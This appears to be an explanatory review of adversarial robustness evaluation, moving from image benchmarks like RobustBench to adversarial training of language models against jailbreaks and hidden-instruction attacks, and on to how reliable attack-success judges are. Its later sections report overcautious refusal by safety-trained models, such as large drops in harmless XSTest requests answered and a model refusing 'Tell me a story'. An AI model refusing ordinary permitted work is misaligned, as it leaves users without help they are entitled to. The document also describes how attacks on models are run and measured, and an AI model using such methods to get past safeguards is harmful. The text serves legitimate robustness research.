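In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack's changes at the standard limit of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because even a simple detector finds them.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into wave patterns from coarse to fine and measures the strength of each. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then learns to separate clean pictures from attacked ones. The table shows the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped this detector:

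| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the model, while AutoAttack may use the whole budget. The classifier in these tests had no adversarial training, so changes much smaller than 8/255 were enough to fool it. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at lower budgets and concluded that the other attacks still did better against the detector. But a robust model withstands most very small changes, so DeepFool's advantage may not hold for the models that RobustBench ranks.

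None of the attacks tried to avoid the detector, so the results of Lorenz and colleagues apply to an attacker who doesn't know it exists. An attacker who does know can search for a picture that fools both parts of the system, as the attacks on detectors described earlier did. This problem is well known, and *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) cites a paper titled "Adversarial examples are not easily detected: Bypassing ten detection methods".

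False alarms are another difficulty. The CIFAR-10 detector caught every AutoAttack picture, but its published F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 96.3%. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, that score implies that the detector also flagged about 8% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one picture in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught.

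Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on small pictures don't carry over to larger ones. In their tests, AutoAttack became easier to detect as the resolution of the ImageNet pictures increased, while the success of DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack stayed about the same. This evidence is about detection, so it doesn't show how the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model changes with resolution.

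### Random corruptions and chosen ones

Many systems face bad weather and poor cameras more often than attackers. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for image corruptions like these. The test applies several types of corruption at several levels of severity and averages the accuracy over all of them, without an attacker choosing the worst case.

A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose 3 of every 100 possible fog patterns cause a model to misclassify a certain picture. The model's average accuracy on foggy versions of that picture is 97%, but an attacker who can choose the pattern always succeeds. An attacker who can only try patterns at random has an even chance of success after about 23 attempts.

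Kang and colleagues compared random fog, snow and noise with versions chosen to fool the classifier. The random versions had little effect on classifiers, while the chosen ones caused confident errors. The chosen snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so the errors came from their arrangement rather than from heavier snow. A good score on random corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker.

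Adversarial training often helps with corruptions too. Croce and colleagues found that robust models tended to be considerably more accurate than standard-trained ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, especially if they were trained against ℓ2 attacks. Among robust models, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted pictures and on similar pictures from other sources. For a system with no likely attacker, though, the corruption score is the more direct measure, and methods such as AugMix may improve it with less loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

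### Real attacks and official guidance

Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, warn that a model can score well on the benchmark and still be unsafe in actual use, because norm-bounded changes and common corruptions may not represent every realistic threat. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

There is little evidence about what real attackers do. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads, but their source is a research paper on defeating such blockers, not a record of incidents. The attacks on stop signs and face recognition mentioned above also come from researchers. Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness testing, found no field studies of attacks on working systems among them, and says no academic laboratory monitors deployed systems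 on the scale such studies would need. This makes it hard to say how often real attackers stay within 8/255, or whether they use norm-bounded changes at all.

The US standards institute NIST has published a guide, AI 100-2e2025, which Talluri calls the authoritative taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce their effects. A taxonomy can help an evaluator list the possible threats to a system before choosing a perturbation limit.

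In the European Union, the relevant provision is Article 15 of the AI Act. According to Talluri, Panfili and colleagues were the first to systematically compare its wording with the technical vocabulary of robustness, and they found legal difficulties in turning the article into standards. Talluri's testing software links its results to the Act and to NIST's risk management framework, but those links are Talluri's interpretation as an independent developer.

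## Adversarial training and robustness scores for language models

Language models also show a trade-off between robustness and ordinary usefulness, but both are harder to measure than in image classifiers. Adversarial training works in basically the same way, and it still needs new adversarial examples as the model learns. *MixAT* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded on 25% of harmful test requests after Llama 3 8B was trained this way, compared with 52.5% when the training examples came only from the original model.

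An attacker can raise a pixel value in an image by 1/255, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two tokens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that gradient methods cannot search over text directly, because turning text into tokens is not differentiable.

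Language models also have no agreed perturbation budget. Translating a sentence changes every word but keeps the meaning, while adding the single word "not" reverses it, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety training therefore has a different goal. An image classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, but a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Without a fixed set of allowed changes, robust accuracy has no exact equivalent for language models.

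Finally, a program can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a written answer is harmful. *Position* (2025) argues that these problems are less clearly defined than the older ones, and harder to solve and evaluate.

### Perturbing internal representations

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to train models on perturbed embeddings of harmful requests. For each request x, ten gradient steps look for a perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely, with a limit on how far each embedding can move. Training then minimises

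$$\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where y is a refusal, $x_u$ a harmless prompt and $y_u$ a good answer to it. The first term penalises the harmful answer, the second rewards the refusal, and the third rewards useful answers to harmless prompts.

The third term matters because a model can do very well on the other two by refusing everything. In this invented example, a lower loss is better:

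| Model | Probability of harmful answer | Probability of refusal | Probability of good answer to harmless prompt | First two terms | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −4.50 | −3.81 |
| Refuses everything | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −6.90 | −2.29 |

Without the third term, training would favour the model that refuses everything.

Searching over embeddings takes much less computation than searching over text. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on altered text, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one adversarial example, compared with 20 for the embedding method. Over a whole training run, one of the two methods from Xhonneux and colleagues used about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2.

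Latent adversarial training perturbs values deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt positions. They expected deeper perturbations to work better because deeper layers represent more abstract features. Combined with embedding perturbations, this method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and made Llama 2 at least as robust on nearly every test.

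Most perturbed embeddings match no actual text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect against altered text. Fu and Wang (2026) give a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved that, for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, an upper bound on the error under attack falls as the training perturbations grow. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under text attacks, but their reported p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models.

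Training with embedding perturbations does not always protect a model better than training on fixed text examples. *SecPO* (2026) studied attacks that hide instructions in material a model is processing. These attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on fixed text examples, and 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after training with six versions that used embedding perturbations. In one of the six, doubling the search from five steps to ten lowered attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

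### Capability scores and needless refusals

Such a large fall in a capability score is unusual. The main drawback is more often that the model refuses harmless requests. The next table gives results from *MixAT*, whose method perturbs the embeddings of both original and reworded requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Each pair shows the same model before and after adversarial training.

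| Model | MMLU | XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests on which any attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 56.2% → 55.8% | 98.8% → 74.0% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% → 59.1% | 98.0% → 40.0% | 90.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.7% → 75.6% | 99.2% → 40.4% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.1% → 80.7% | 98.8% → 47.2% | 100% → 7.5% |

MMLU scores fell by at most about two points, while the share of harmless requests answered fell by 25 to 59 points. The last column is based on only 40 harmful requests, so a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The improvements are far larger than that.

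MMLU scores don't reflect most of the refusals because evaluators usually run the test without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on such a test. In the *MixAT* tests, Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored only 0.1 points below the original Zephyr on MMLU, but it answered just 30% of 40 simple harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please", so it had partly learned to refuse a style of wording.

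The measured drop in answered requests also depends on how evaluators score the original model. Hu and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 8B answered 66.0% of XSTest requests, compared with 98.0% in the table. After training with one variant of MixAT, the scores are close, at 45.6% in Hu and colleagues' paper and 47.6% in the other. The drop is therefore about 20 points in the first paper and 50 in the second, so before-and-after differences are comparable only within a study.

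Refusing more can also make a model look robust. A language model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, because usefulness is tested on separate prompts, whereas an image classifier that always gives the same answer has low robust accuracy. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial case. One version of its method reduced attack success on Llama 3 8B from 5% to zero, but the model then answered only 26 of 40 harmless queries, down from all 40. A model trained with another version still answered all 40, with an attack success rate of 4.5%.

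Tests find more refusals when the harmless prompts look toxic. Sheshadri and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B answered 99.8% of the harmless requests in their own test. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used harmless prompts chosen to look toxic, and a model with latent adversarial training refused 99% of them, compared with 53% for the original model. Training can also make models refuse ordinary prompts more often. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8B model only on adversarial prompts cut attack success on one test from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%.

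For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the cost of adversarial training is fewer completed tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) measured success on 97 harmless tasks before and after training against hidden instructions. An 8B Llama model completed 39 tasks before training. After training on example responses, it completed 15 or 16, depending on the training data. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks in its own attempts, it completed 25 to 29.

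Models that refuse more requests are not always safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. This doesn't contradict the before-and-after results, because the 21 models differ in more than the strength of their safety training.

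Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness, much as they can with β in TRADES. *MixAT* stores the weight changes from training separately and multiplies them by a scaling factor. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 caused many more refusals. Hu and colleagues varied the settings of several methods and compared their robustness at settings where the models answered similar shares of harmless requests. Their own method, which trains on more varied prompts from a generative model, was still more robust than the others, so its advantage didn't come only from refusing more requests.

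### Test prompts and attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. Hu and colleagues measured a success rate of 4% for one attack on Llama 3 8B with embedding-based adversarial training. The rate was 88% when they counted every request for which any of five attacks succeeded, compared with 36% for their own method. Defences that did well on fixed test sets have often failed against attacks tuned to them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that fewer outside researchers will run such adaptive tests on language models, because the models and attacks need so much computing power.

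A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack's measured success rate depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the attack's success rate is 50% with one attempt, 99.9% if one success in ten attempts is enough, and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that papers with different rules for repeated success can report very different rates for the same attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that rates are comparable only if the prompts, the number of attempts and the method of combining the results match.

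### How reliable the judges are

The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate several-fold, even when the responses are identical. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across evaluators and models, while human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, mostly clear refusals. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled harmful. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

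A total can be plausible even when many of the individual judgements behind it are wrong. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, which implies a success rate of 5.6%, not far from the human figure of 4.6%. But only 13 of those 58 responses were harmful by the human labels, and the tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses.

Judges do worse on difficult responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, although it swaps the percentages for the two groups. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The paper left out responses that the first judge had labelled safe. Most of those would be refusals that are easy to judge, so accuracy on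 all responses should be higher. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also chose many difficult cases for a human audit of 240 responses. The two human raters settled on "ambiguous" for 108. On the other 132, GPT-4o and Llama Guard each agreed with them about 78% of the time.

More attempts can make an attack look stronger because the judge's false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, an attack with 1,000 attempts per request would appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

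The judge's errors can also favour one model over another. *SARSteer* (2025) checked 500 responses and found that the judge had called 43 safe ones unsafe and missed three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and the judge catches every harmful answer. If it also flags 2% of the first model's safe answers and 10% of the second's, because the second explains its refusals, the reported rates of harmful answers are 11.8% and 19%.

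Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the output could increase by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. Because judge errors can overstate or understate robustness, a language model's score is not a reliable upper or lower bound, unlike an image classifier's accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

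### Whether larger models gain more

Language models trained as classifiers avoid the problem of judges, because their answers can be checked against labels. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used such models for most of the tests in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, on tasks such as recognising spam. The models in one family ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to below 20% on the largest, but on spam, one increase in size of more than fiftyfold made attacks more successful.

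Adversarial training helped models of every size, and on several tasks it reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more. They kept any initial advantage over smaller models but didn't widen it. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. It did on CIFAR-10, but language models' accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

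Larger models adapted better when the altered text appeared in a slightly different position than in training, but no model size gave reliable protection against a bigger change of position. At any given size, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues.

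Larger models do not reliably avoid needless refusals after safety training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% in a 3B model, and rose less in the 8B model. But *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that safety training with nearly 4,000 examples pushed refusals of harmless but toxic-seeming prompts above 20% in a 70B Llama model, while the rate in a 72B Qwen model stayed stable.
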